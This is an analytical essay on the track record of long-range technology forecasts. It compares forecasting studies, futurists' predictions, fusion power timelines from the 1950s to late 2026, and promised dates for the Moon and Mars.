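The tolerance rule looks stricter, but it gets easier as the horizon grows. A ten-year forecast can be three years out in either direction, and a 30-year forecast can be nine. Mullins compared her forecasters with someone who guesses at random, assuming that the event could fall in any of 59 years. For a forecast *t* years ahead, the guesser's chance of a hit is

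$$\frac{1 + 0.6t}{59}$$

which is 12% at ten years and 32% at 30. She averaged this over horizons from 1 to 36 years and got 21%, well below the 36% that the forecasters achieved. But none of her forecasts looked less than ten years ahead. Averaged from 10 to 36 years, the guesser scores 25%.

The comparison changes more when the horizons are separated. Ten-year forecasts hit 34% of the time, nearly three times the guesser's rate. Forecasts of more than 20 years hit 37% of the time, but over those horizons the guesser would average about 31%. Mullins reports that accuracy did not depend on the length of the forecast, which is true of the hit rate. Measured against guessing, most of the forecasters' advantage had gone after 20 years. (The guesser is imaginary, and a different assumption about the 59 years would move all these figures.)

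Studies that use the same rule can still get different results. Fye and colleagues found that 14% of forecasts beyond ten years were correct, while Mullins, who worked on both studies, later found 33% for horizons of 11 to 20 years. The choice of documents might explain the difference, because Open Philanthropy, which paid for the second study, picked them partly for their analytical rigour. Mullins's team also excluded 43% of the usable forecasts because it lacked the time or information to check them. Her study covered a wider range of subjects, but that can't explain its higher figure, because its technology forecasts did slightly better than its average.

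### Computing and everything else

Two studies using different methods found that forecasts about information and communications technology were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. When Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's innovations into nine fields, about 80% of those in computing and communications were correct, and no other field did better than 50%. Kott and Perconti studied a different set of forecasts, made a generation later by different people. Forecasts about sensing, communication, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87 out of 1 for accuracy, compared with 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Forecasts about weapons that fire directly at a visible target, including lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored only 0.50.

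Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its trends were already visible in 1967. Chips were getting cheaper and more capable at a steady rate, and a forecaster who expected this to continue would have done well. Mullins's results fit that explanation. Forecasts that extended a measured trend were correct 49% of the time, compared with 17% for those that relied on expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts she studied came from a single 1964 report, so the 17% may reflect the quality of that report as much as the value of asking experts.

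Forecasts of computing power and of what software can do belong to the group with the good record. Cheap energy depends on building machines, and the record there is worse. Ten of Mullins's 32 energy forecasts were correct. Nobody has scored a comparable set of forecasts about discoveries in fundamental physics, and it is hard to think of a trend that would help predict them.

### How confident the forecasters were

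Kahn and Wiener were right about 45% of the innovations they forecast, but they appear to have expected a much higher share. They wrote that "a responsible opinion" could be found to argue that each innovation was very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases.

That sentence is ambiguous. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) considers a charitable reading, in which Kahn and Wiener gave most of the items a "great likelihood" of perhaps 65–90%. But the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If everything on this second list really was less likely than everything on the first, then every item on the first list had to be above 83%. Muehlhauser therefore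 leans towards the harsh reading, in which they expected 90–95% of the 100 innovations to arrive.

On that reading, their calibration was very poor. Muehlhauser notes that untrained people answering general-knowledge questions are typically right 70–80% of the time when they claim to be 90% sure. If Kahn and Wiener had put 92.5% on every item and 45 had come true, their average Brier score would have been 0.47, nearly twice the penalty for answering 50% every time. Their actual success rate falls well within the range they gave for the *less likely* list.

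In their defence, they also wrote that the book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser finds this hard to reconcile with the hundreds of statements in it that look like predictions. He is more troubled by the lack of a baseline. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to put probabilities on the same 100 items, so we can't tell how many of the correct forecasts were obvious at the time.

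### The argument over famous futurists

Holden Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, has argued that AI could make this the most important century in human history. A common reply is that claims about the distant future are nearly always wrong. Karnofsky tested this in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had a small firm, Arb Research, grade the predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought a lot about technology but were famous for their stories, so he wasn't simply picking people who had been right.

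Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and ignored the novels. Karnofsky used only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, and he calculated each writer's score without the ambiguous cases and near misses. The last column below puts them back in and gives no credit for them:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's score | Score out of all predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
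| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky considers Asimov's forecasting record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and look at photographs on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke, writing in 1960, imagined factories that would use cheap fusion power to extract metals from seawater, perhaps before the end of the century. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were easy ones, such as the absence of time travel. Of the 17 difficult predictions that Arb could clearly mark right or wrong, he got one right.

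The most disputed record is that of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts that technology will keep accelerating. Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were correct, counting 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Karnofsky cites a 2013 project in which independent volunteers judged Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 to be true or weakly true about as often as false or weakly false. In a 2020 follow-up on his predictions for 2019, those judged false or weakly false outnumbered those judged true or weakly true by almost three to one.

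On a still stricter reading, only 4 of the 59 gradable items (7%) on a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions came true as worded. A supporter had cited that list for the 86% claim. Only about 3% of the gradable predictions in roughly the first half of physicist Michio Kaku's 1997 book *Visions* came true, although Kaku wrote in the book that his forecasts would be more reliable than other people's because he had interviewed more than 150 scientists.

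Some of these disagreements are about facts, and anyone can settle them by looking up the figures or comparing the Wikipedia list with what Kurzweil wrote. In 2001, he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year every year within ten years. The actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. The prediction failed, and the list left it out.

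The volunteers' results in the 2020 project also depend on how their votes are combined, although Kurzweil's record for 2019 looks bad under both methods. Pooling all the votes gives about 12% true. If the votes on each prediction are averaged first, only 3 of the 105 predictions round to "true", and 32 score close to "false". Pooling is misleading here because the volunteers could skip questions, so some predictions got more votes than others. Averaging is also biased, because a single dissenter can move a prediction out of the "true" category.

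Differences in scoring rules explain most of the rest. If a prediction comes true two years late, a grader interested in the direction of technology would count it as correct, but one judging whether it was reliable enough to plan a factory around would not. Graders can also differ over predictions that are partly right, and over what counts as a prediction. Arb marked as clearly right a passage that only asked whether computers would make professional sport less interesting, which a strict grader would refuse to score. A futurist can also reach a respectable percentage by including enough safe forecasts, such as no human extinction or more pollution, even if every bold claim fails.

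Karnofsky concedes that he has no benchmark for what counts as a good record. Both camps could accept his view that past forecasters were overconfident but could still say interesting things about the future with a reasonable chance of being right. He thinks a 50% hit rate on hard questions would be enough to take forecasts of transformative AI seriously. Such a record does seem to justify paying attention to a possibility, but it gives very little support to any particular predicted year.

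### Whether it comes and when it comes

Much of this evidence doesn't test predicted dates. Most of the science-fiction writers' predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Of the 458 predictions in the table, only 25 were difficult, concerned technology itself and had a definite date. Eleven of those were right, seven were wrong and seven were unclear. Albright's judges and Kott and Perconti's scientists used a single deadline for the whole set, so their results don't show how early or late each item arrived.

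Mullins has the best data on timing. Of her 423 forecasts, 152 came true within the tolerance and another 84 came true too early or too late. For the remaining 187, her team recorded no date at which the event happened. So about two-thirds of the misses were forecasts of things that, as far as anyone could establish, hadn't happened by the time of the study. (Some of them predicted that an existing state of affairs would continue, and for those the team did not look for a date.)

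Among the 236 events that did happen, the forecast date was wrong by about six years on average. Early and late arrivals roughly balanced, and Mullins concluded that long-term forecasts are equally likely to be too early or too late, but this calculation leaves out events that haven't happened. Suppose a forecaster predicts that ten inventions will arrive in 2000. Five arrive between 1996 and 2004, averaging 2000, and the other five still haven't arrived by 2018. The average error for the five that arrived is zero, but the other five are each at least 18 years late, so the ten forecasts were at least nine years too early on average. The balance Mullins found is therefore no reason to think that a date for commercial fusion, which nobody has achieved, is as likely to be too late as too early.

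The 1964 report by Gordon and Helmer, which came out of RAND's early work on the Delphi method, supplied nearly all of the 58 expert forecasts in Mullins's analysis. Nineteen of the 58 events happened, on average about six years earlier than the experts had predicted. Mullins's team found no arrival date for the other 39. Adding a decade to every forecast to correct for the panel's optimism about those 39 would have made the 19 dates less accurate and still left the 39 without an arrival date.

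## Fusion power: the dates promised and what happened

Physicists began predicting dates for fusion power in the 1950s, and governments and companies have done so ever since. In this table, a slip is the number of years between the promised date and the event. "So far" means the event hadn't happened by December 2026, and "planned" means the slip is calculated from a current schedule, which may change again.

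| Made | By | Milestone | Promised | Outcome | Slip in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha | A method of releasing fusion energy under control | By 1975 | 1994 or 2022, depending on the test | 19 or 47 |
| 1968 | David Rose | Fusion power in the grid | 1993–2003 | Not yet | 23 so far |
| 1976 | US government plan, middle budget | Experimental reactor making net electricity | About 1991 | Not yet | 35 so far |
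| 1976 | US government plan, middle budget | Demonstration power plant | 1998 | Not yet | 28 so far |
| 2000s | National Ignition Facility | Ignition | 2010, then 2012 | December 2022 | 12, then 10 |
| 2006 | ITER | Start of operation | 2016 | Now 2034 | 18 planned |
| 2016 | ITER | Operation with full fusion fuel | 2035 | Now 2039 | 4 planned |
| 2014 | Lockheed Martin | Prototype reactor | 2019 | Not yet | 7 so far |
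| 2014 | Lockheed Martin | Working reactor | 2024 | Not yet | 2 so far |
| 2021 | Helion | Net electricity from a prototype | 2024 | Not yet, and Helion dropped the goal | 2 so far |
| 2021 | Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Test reactor SPARC running | 2025 | Now 2027 | 2 planned |
| 2023 | Helion | Power plant at 50 megawatts | About 2029 | Now 2029 or 2030 | 0 or 1 planned |

Bhabha, who ran India's atomic energy programme, made his prediction while presiding over a United Nations conference in Geneva. He didn't mention electricity, so on a generous reading the prediction could be counted as fulfilled in 1994, when a machine at Princeton produced a record 10.7 megawatts of fusion power, according to Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*. The machine was a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma away from its walls. Plasma is the hot, electrically charged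 gas in which fusion takes place. But the machine used more power than it released, and if the prediction required a gain above 1, it wasn't fulfilled until 2022.

Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints a more careful forecast by Rose, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Rose said that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that. Even with a ten-year range, his forecast was at least 23 years too early.

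Lockheed Martin, the American arms maker, promised a fusion reactor small enough to fit in a shipping container. It said it would build a test version within a year, a prototype within five years and a working machine within another five. Ian Hutchinson of MIT said it was as if someone had drawn a cartoon and announced that they would fly to Mars with it. Fumento writes that by 2017 the project had got little further than a confinement experiment.

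The table isn't a fair sample, because people remember the promises that failed. But it includes the official schedule of a programme that did about a third of the world's fusion research in 1976, and nothing in the table came early.

### Five budgets and five dates

The American government published several dates in 1976, and 1998 was only the middle one. They appear in ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the Energy Research and Development Administration, a forerunner of today's Department of Energy. Its planners pointed out that other people would decide how much the country needed fusion and what to spend on it. They therefore drew up five programmes, which they called Logics:

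| Logic | How the money arrives | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | At an arbitrary level, for basic research | Possibly never | Not given |
| II | Slowly, so new projects wait for funds | Early 21st century (the budget runs to 2005) | $16.2 billion |
| III | Amply, so projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Fast enough to attack most problems in parallel | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
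| V | At once, for every reasonable request | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

These totals are in 1978 dollars. From Logic II to Logic IV, faster programmes cost less in total because staff and laboratories cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year for as long as the work lasts. Logic V costs more because its construction spending is far higher, including more than twice as much on alternatives to the tokamak. Logics II and III differ mainly in yearly spending, which averages about $580 million under II and $740 million under III.

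Under Logic III, the Princeton tokamak would start in 1981, a larger machine would test ignition in the mid-1980s, an experimental reactor would make net electricity by about 1991, and the demonstration plant would follow in 1998. At fixed dates, the planners would grade the physics and engineering results so far as good, fair or poor, and use those grades to choose the next machine.

So the date could change even on a fixed budget. The magnetic mirror, a rival to the tokamak, traps plasma between two regions of strong magnetic field. With the same Logic III budget, a mirror demonstration plant would start in 2001 if the results were good, in 2004 in the reference case and in 2009 if they were disappointing. The planners gave no probabilities for these outcomes and admitted they couldn't say how the overall risk differed between the five Logics. But anyone who read the whole plan would have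 known that the 1998 date depended on both a budget and a run of good results.

The U.S. target date for fusion power outlasted the conditions under which it was set. In 1980, President Jimmy Carter signed a law that made it a national goal to operate a demonstration fusion plant at the turn of the century. Five years later, the U.S. Department of Energy (1985) said that energy and economic circumstances had changed and that its priorities had to change with them. By 1990 the target had slipped to 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* reports that the fusion budget fell by 40% in fiscal year 1996 and that Congress told the programme to put more emphasis on science.

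### How much of the delay money explains

Fusion researchers often say that fusion was late because it was underfunded. Paz-Soldan, who directs a fusion research centre at Columbia University, argues in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that funding was "sub-critical" for much of fusion's history. He says it rose with the oil crisis of the 1970s and collapsed after oil prices fell in the 1980s.

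The 1976 plan makes it possible to check this. By the end of fiscal year 1990, the United States had spent about $11 billion on the programme since it began, in 1990 dollars. Consumer prices doubled between 1978 and 1990, so that is roughly $5.5 billion in the plan's dollars. Adding up the plan's yearly budgets for the same period gives the comparison:

| Budget line | Total in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|
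| Logic III, fiscal years 1978–1990 | $8.9 billion |
| Logic II, fiscal years 1978–1990 | $5.8 billion |
| Actual spending, from the 1950s to 1990 | About $5.5 billion |

Even counting 25 years of earlier spending, the actual figure is below the budget for Logic II, the slowest programme for which the planners gave a date. They expected Logic II to produce a demonstration plant around 2005, and warned that a programme at the level of Logic I might never produce a practical system. The forecast date of 1998 was never tested, because it depended on funding that never came.

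The step that was funded went fairly well. The Princeton tokamak, due in mid-1981, started in 1982. Years of low funding may also have done more damage than the budget figures alone suggest. Carlos Romero Talamás, who founded a fusion company, says in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* (2026) that many colleagues changed fields when funding ran out and didn't come back when it returned, so the field lost practical experience.

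The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, missed its target dates, and underfunding is a poor explanation. NIF cost at least $4 billion, about four times the original estimate, and opened in 2009, six years late. Its scientists aimed to reach ignition in 2010 and then in 2012. In 2013, the lasers delivered about 1.8 megajoules per shot and the fuel released 14 kilojoules, less than 1% of that. The fuel pellet has to implode almost perfectly evenly, because small irregularities grow as it shrinks and spoil the compression. Arianna Gleason of the SLAC laboratory told Gizmodo that researchers still don't fully understand these instabilities.

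Pessimistic forecasts about fusion also did badly. A 2016 Department of Energy review said the question was whether, not when, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) could reach ignition in its configuration at the time. NIF reached ignition in 2022, with a single-shot yield more than 200 times what it had achieved in 2013.

ITER is an international tokamak under construction in southern France, and its estimated cost had quadrupled by 2017. Some of its later problems were unrelated to plasma. Engineers found cracks in the cooling pipes of a heat shield, caused by stress from bending and welding combined with chlorine left over from silver plating. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026) reports that ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of piping, that it had to lift out a section it had already installed, and that the delay added about €5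 billion to the cost. More money at the start might have paid for better testing, but problems like these come mostly from building something so large for the first time.

Tokamaks also struggled to reach a gain of 1. The Joint European Torus, a large, well-funded machine in England, set a record in 1997 by producing 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of input, a gain of about 0.67. Turbulence carries heat out of a plasma, and sudden instabilities can end the reaction. Bigger machines hold heat better, which is one reason ITER is so large and therefore so slow to build.

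Two other problems have hardly been tested at full scale. The first is that fusion neutrons damage the reactor's own structure, and engineers need a strong source of such neutrons to find out which materials survive. A facility in Spain will do this work, but builders started its main building only in August 2026, according to Europa Press' *DONES actualiza el acceso a nuevos observadores al proyecto de materiales* (2026). The second is the supply of tritium, the scarcer of the two heavy forms of hydrogen that most designs burn. A plant producing one gigawatt of fusion heat would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium a year, roughly twice the usual estimates of the world's civilian stock. It would have to breed its own from lithium, which researchers have so far done only in the laboratory.

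Lack of money probably explains why the United States had no demonstration plant in 1998. A better-funded programme would probably also have tackled the materials and tritium problems decades ago, since Logic III set aside $875 million for engineering facilities, including neutron sources and a tritium plant. But lack of money is a weaker explanation for the delays at NIF and ITER, which were funded and still late. Their record suggests that a fully funded demonstration plant would also have missed the 1998 date.

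Private investors are now partly testing the argument. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that grew out of research at MIT, has raised $4 billion, which it says is about 30% of all the capital the industry has raised (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). That implies an industry total of around $13 billion. Prices have roughly quintupled since 1978, so Logic III would cost nearly $80 billion today. The industry has raised about a sixth of that, spread over more than 50 companies with different designs.

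### Why ignition was not a power plant

In December 2022, NIF produced more fusion energy than its lasers delivered to the target. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, writing for Commonwealth, notes that no other machine has yet done this. How impressive the result looks depends on where the accountant stands:

| Quantity, for one shot | Energy |
|---|---|
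| Electricity that the lasers consumed | About 422 megajoules |
| Laser light that reached the target | 2.05 megajoules |
| Fusion energy released | 3.15 megajoules |
| Electricity a 40% efficient turbine would make from it | 1.26 megajoules |

TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) gives the figures for electricity consumed and fusion energy released. NIF has no turbine, so the last row is hypothetical. Dividing the third row by the second gives a fusion gain of about 1.5, the result that made headlines. Dividing the fourth by the first gives 0.003, meaning that an attached power station would have returned three units of electricity for every 1,000 consumed.

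To break even on electricity with these lasers, a single shot would have to release 422/0.4, or about 1,055 megajoules, a gain of more than 500. If lasers delivered 15% of their electricity to the target as light, compared with about 0.5% at NIF, a gain of around 17 would be enough to run them, though not the rest of the plant.

A power station would also have to fire far more often than NIF, which fires one to three times a day. Gleason estimates that a plant would need about ten shots a second. Three shots a day at 3.15 megajoules each would average 109 watts of heat, about as much as a person gives off while sitting still. At ten shots a second, each target would have to be cheap as well as perfect, and the optics would have to survive hundreds of thousands of shots a day.

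The government built NIF to study nuclear weapons, so none of this is a criticism of it. Tammy Ma, who directs fusion technology at the same laboratory, told Gizmodo that NIF was never meant to be efficient and that it had by then achieved ignition ten times. The 2022 result settled an argument about physics, but it was an input milestone, and four years later fusion has yet to produce net electricity.

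### Helion, SPARC and ITER in late 2026

Helion, which Altman backs, has the nearest deadline. In 2023, it agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a plant that would be online by 2028 and reach at least 50 megawatts after a one-year ramp-up, according to TRT World's *Microsoft signs energy deal with nuclear fusion company Helion*. Helion is building the plant, called Orion, in Malaga, Washington.

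*Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Helion had removed from its website a prediction that its Orion plant would produce electricity by 2028. Helion now promises "initial operations" that year, without defining the term. Its public affairs director had also told a conference that "in no universe" would the plant reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. Full power won't come before 2029 or 2030.

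The statement about full power barely changes the original promise, because a plant that comes online during 2028 and takes a year to ramp up was always likely to reach 50 megawatts in 2029. The vagueness of the 2028 requirement matters more. According to the same director, the contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of that year, and it is unclear whether that includes supplying any electricity. If it doesn't, Helion could meet its deadline with a plant that only draws power. The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?* reports that Helion must pay Microsoft penalties if it fails. Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, told the newspaper in April that the company was on track, adding, "But I worry about it."

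Helion has retreated further from its original goal for Polaris, the prototype that precedes Orion. In 2021 it said that it could demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. Polaris started running late that year, and in January 2026 it fused deuterium and tritium and reached 150 million degrees Celsius, according to POWER's *Helion Announces Fusion Milestone, Moves Closer to Commercial Deployment*. Helion says a commercial plant needs 250 to 300 million degrees. The goal for Polaris is now only to demonstrate "electricity from fusion", which a machine can do while consuming far more electricity than it makes. Helion explained that the term "net electricity" was not well defined and had caused confusion, although it is in common use.

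Some physicists doubt that the design can work at all. Neuhauser describes a paper in which Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. In another paper, Karl Lackner examined Helion's assumption that the nuclei in the fuel can stay much hotter than the electrons around them, which radiate energy away if they heat up too. He found that the temperature gap probably won't last in a power plant. Helion replies that it recovers electrical energy far more efficiently than older estimates assume, and that each pulse ends before the nuclei cool.

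Regulators and investors have been more encouraging. *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę* (Łysoń, 2026) reports that in June the state's health department issued two licences that Orion needed, covering radioactive materials and air emissions. A week after Neuhauser's article, Helion announced that its latest funding round had grown to $500 million, according to *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* (Stiffler, 2026). If Orion reaches full power in 2030, it will have about a year to turn a profit before Altman's five-year forecast runs out.

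Commonwealth is building SPARC, a compact tokamak in Massachusetts with unusually strong superconducting magnets. Its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, expects SPARC to pass a gain of 1 in 2027 and a 400-megawatt plant called ARC to join the grid in the early 2030s, according to Zawya's *Fusion could anchor future clean energy mix, says CFS CEO*. Joe Paluska, the company's marketing chief, said in January 2026 that fusion wasn't 30 years away but "actually two years away", as the Los Angeles Times' *The 'Power Move'* (2026) reports. He was talking about switching on SPARC, a test machine that will generate no electricity, whereas the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away is about power stations.

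Paluska said that SPARC was then roughly 70% complete. In late July, Mumgaard put it at about 80% and had no update on the completion date, according to POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. At that rate of ten percentage points in a little under seven months, the last 20 would take until about September 2027, which would leave only a few months of that year to start the machine and reach a gain of 1. This is a crude extrapolation from two round numbers, and the last fifth of a project can go faster or much slower than the rest.

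ITER has moved its start date several times. Sözcü reports an 18-year delay, which implies an original date of about 2016, while Fumento, writing in 2017, treats 2020 as the original. The 2016 schedule put the start in 2025, and the current one, from 2024, puts it in 2034. So the planned start was about ten years away in 2006, nine in 2016 and ten in 2024.

The last of these delays is smaller than it looks. The 2025 start would have been a brief test of a partly finished machine, and ITER now plans to install more of the equipment first. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* (2026) reports that full magnetic energy moved by only three years, from 2033 to 2036. 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* reports that operation with deuterium and tritium moved by four years, from 2035 to 2039.

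ITER's assembly has recently gone well. OKdiario's *Europa tardó 16 años en fabricar su parte de la cámara* (2026) reports that the last large component of the machine's core arrived on 2 October 2026. Six of the nine sections of the reactor chamber are in place, and the sixth was installed almost half a year early. Even if ITER keeps to its schedule and reaches its design gain of 10, it won't generate electricity. A successor is meant to do that, but designers have barely begun work on it.

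### Is the wait getting shorter?

The predicted wait for fusion power may have grown over time, rather than staying at 30 years as the old joke has it. In *Fusion power's future*, a letter written after 60 years in the field, Turchi (2022) recalls that when the research programmes were 10 years old, the reactor was 10 years away. When they were 20 years old, it was 20 years away, and by 2022 a commercially viable reactor could be more than 50 years away. If the predicted wait always equals the age of the programme, the promised date moves back two years every year. Laplace's rule gives almost exactly the same wait, so the experts in Turchi's briefings predicted no better than the formula.

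Turchi was relying on memory, and the documented dates fit his pattern only loosely. The predicted waits stayed long, but they didn't grow in step with the programme's age. Counting from 1951, the programme was 17 years old when Rose predicted a wait of 25 to 35 years, 25 when the 1976 planners projected 22 years under Logic III, and 39 when the American target was 30 years away.

More recently, they have shrunk. Shutaro Takeda of Kyoto University, who also co-founded a fusion company, reviewed 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that said when fusion would arrive. He told Gizmodo that fusion was 28.3 years away 20 years earlier and is now only 17.8 years away, and concluded that there is progress. There is, but 20 years passed and the wait fell by only 10.5. Counting from 2023, when his review appeared, the expected date moved from about 2031 to about 2041. If the wait keeps shrinking at that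 rate, it will reach zero in the late 2050s. (The publications are by different people with different events in mind, so nobody should plan a power station around this.)

Fusion companies expect to be much quicker. In a 2022 survey by their trade body, the Fusion Industry Association, about three in four expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s. Neuhauser found in 2026 that almost every developer except Helion was aiming for the 2030s at the earliest. Companies that need to raise money have a strong reason to give a date within an investor's lifetime, but they also know their own machines better than outsiders do.

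The forecasts again disagree partly because they date different events. TechSpot reports that Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, told the Financial Times he was confident that a pilot plant could make more electricity than it consumes by the late 2030s. That is close to what the companies say. But he expects early plants to need about ten years of testing and puts the first commercial reactor around the middle of the century.

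## Space travel: the dates promised and what happened

Dated predictions about space travel have a better record than those about fusion, mostly because of the Moon landing. In 1961, the United States set out to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, and it did so five months early. Most of the later dates for reaching Mars, flying cheaply to orbit and returning to the Moon were too early. Some well-informed people made the opposite mistake and dismissed things that engineers achieved within a few years.

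### The date that held

When President John F. Kennedy addressed Congress on 25 May 1961, the United States had about 15 minutes of human spaceflight experience. Kennedy (1961), in *Excerpt from the 'Special Message to the Congress on Urgent National Needs'*, asked the country to commit to "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to Earth" before the end of the decade. Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon on 20 July 1969 and returned to Earth four days later.

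Kennedy's goal of a Moon landing was about as clear as a resolution criterion can be. It named a single event and required the astronaut's return to Earth, so a landing alone would not have counted. The only ambiguity was whether the decade ended in December 1969 or December 1970. The physics was also settled. Newton's laws were enough to work out the route, and the remaining problems were in engineering.

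Kennedy's date was a goal rather than a forecast, and he could ask for the money to meet it. He requested an extra $7 billion to $9 billion over five years, an average of less than $2 billion a year, according to the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum's *Reading copy of the President's Special Message to Congress*. NASA, the American space agency, met the date, but the cost exceeded his estimate. The agency's spending rose from under $1 billion in 1961 to almost $6 billion a year at its peak.

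At its peak in 1966, NASA's budget was roughly 4.4% of federal spending, according to Kiplinger's *Why We Think NASA's Budget Is Huge (When It's Really Tiny)*. In 2025 its share was about 0.35%, according to The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. The Apollo-era funding also paid for a spare attempt at landing. If Apollo 11 had turned back without landing, the country might still have met the deadline with Apollo 12, which landed in November 1969.

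### Dates for Mars

Two months after the first landing, a panel led by the vice president laid out what could come next. The Space Task Group's *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969) concluded that NASA was capable of landing people on Mars within 15 years. Like the fusion planners of 1976, the panel tied its dates to budgets:

| Programme | NASA's yearly budget | People leave for Mars |
|---|---|---|
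| Maximum pace | Limited only by technology | 1981 |
| Option I | Rises from $4 billion to $8–10 billion in 1980 | Mid-1980s |
| Option II | $5.7 billion in 1976, nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s | 1986 |
| Option III | As Option II, without the cost of a Mars landing | Decision deferred |
| Lowest | Falls to $2–3 billion | Never, and crewed flight stops after the Apollo missions |

The panel rejected the fastest programme as unaffordable. It said Apollo's fixed date had given NASA a basis for planning and for budget support, but it declined to set a date for Mars. It also noted that public frustration over Soviet successes had faded.

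By 1974, NASA was spending about $3.3 billion a year (about $2.4 billion in 1969 prices), which put it in the table's bottom row. The panel had warned that a budget that small would mean a break in crewed flight, and no American flew in space between July 1975 and April 1981. The 1986 date, like the date of 1998 for a fusion plant, depended on funding that was not provided.

Wernher von Braun, the engineer behind Apollo's Moon rocket, had started out far more cautious. In a 1954 magazine article, which Smithsonian magazine's *Wernher von Braun's Martian Chronicles* quotes, he was sure that people would go to Mars but thought it would be "a century or more" before they were ready. By 1962, he thought a large expedition would be possible in 15 or 20 years. Day, in *Forever Mars*, calls this "quite a leap", and thinks the first answer still looks reasonable. In the table below, "so far" and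 "planned" have the same meaning as in the fusion table:

| Made | By | Milestone | Promised | Slip in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Von Braun | People ready to go to Mars | 2054 or later | Still open |
| 1962 | Von Braun | Large expedition possible | 1977–1982 | 44 so far |
| 1969 | Space Task Group, Option II | People leave for Mars | 1986 | 40 so far |
| 1990 | President George H. W. Bush | American flag on Mars | By 2019 | 7 so far |
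| 2017 | Elon Musk | Two cargo ships land | 2022 | 4 so far |
| 2017 | Musk | People leave for Mars | 2024 | 2 so far |
| 2024 | Musk | Uncrewed ships leave for Mars | 2026 | At least 2 planned |
| 2024 | Musk | People leave for Mars | 2028 | 3–5 planned |

Von Braun's 1962 entry is debatable because he forecast only that an expedition would be *possible*. An engineer could argue that it was possible in 1982 but nobody paid for it.

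Day doesn't count the dates in popular titles, such as Leonard David's 1979 article "Mars in '88", because he regards them as marketing. There have also been many serious proposals. Portree's NASA history traces 50 studies of crewed Mars missions over 50 years, chosen from a much larger pool, and none of them led to a flight.

Day also suggests that research can push the date back. It took decades of spaceflight for doctors to recognise that long missions can make the optic disc swell, which blurs astronauts' vision, sometimes permanently. A crew could reach Mars with badly damaged eyesight, a risk von Braun had no reason to plan for.

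Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, called his 2017 dates "aspirational". By December 2020 he was "highly confident" that people would land on Mars in about six years. In July 2026 he expected people to go in five to seven years and uncrewed cargo no earlier than 2028, according to Jin (2026) in *Илон Маск назвал сроки высадки людей на Марсе*. The middle of that range is six years, one year less than the wait he predicted nine years earlier, in 2017.

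A good launch window to Mars opens only every 26 months, so a one-month delay to a rocket can become a delay of more than two years. In February 2026, Musk put the Moon ahead of Mars, with an uncrewed lunar landing as the goal for March 2027, according to Hi-News.ru's *Илон Маск отказался от Марса* (2026). In June, Space Daily's *Five uncrewed Starship rockets are projected to launch toward Mars* (2026) still projected that five ships would leave in the window opening that November.

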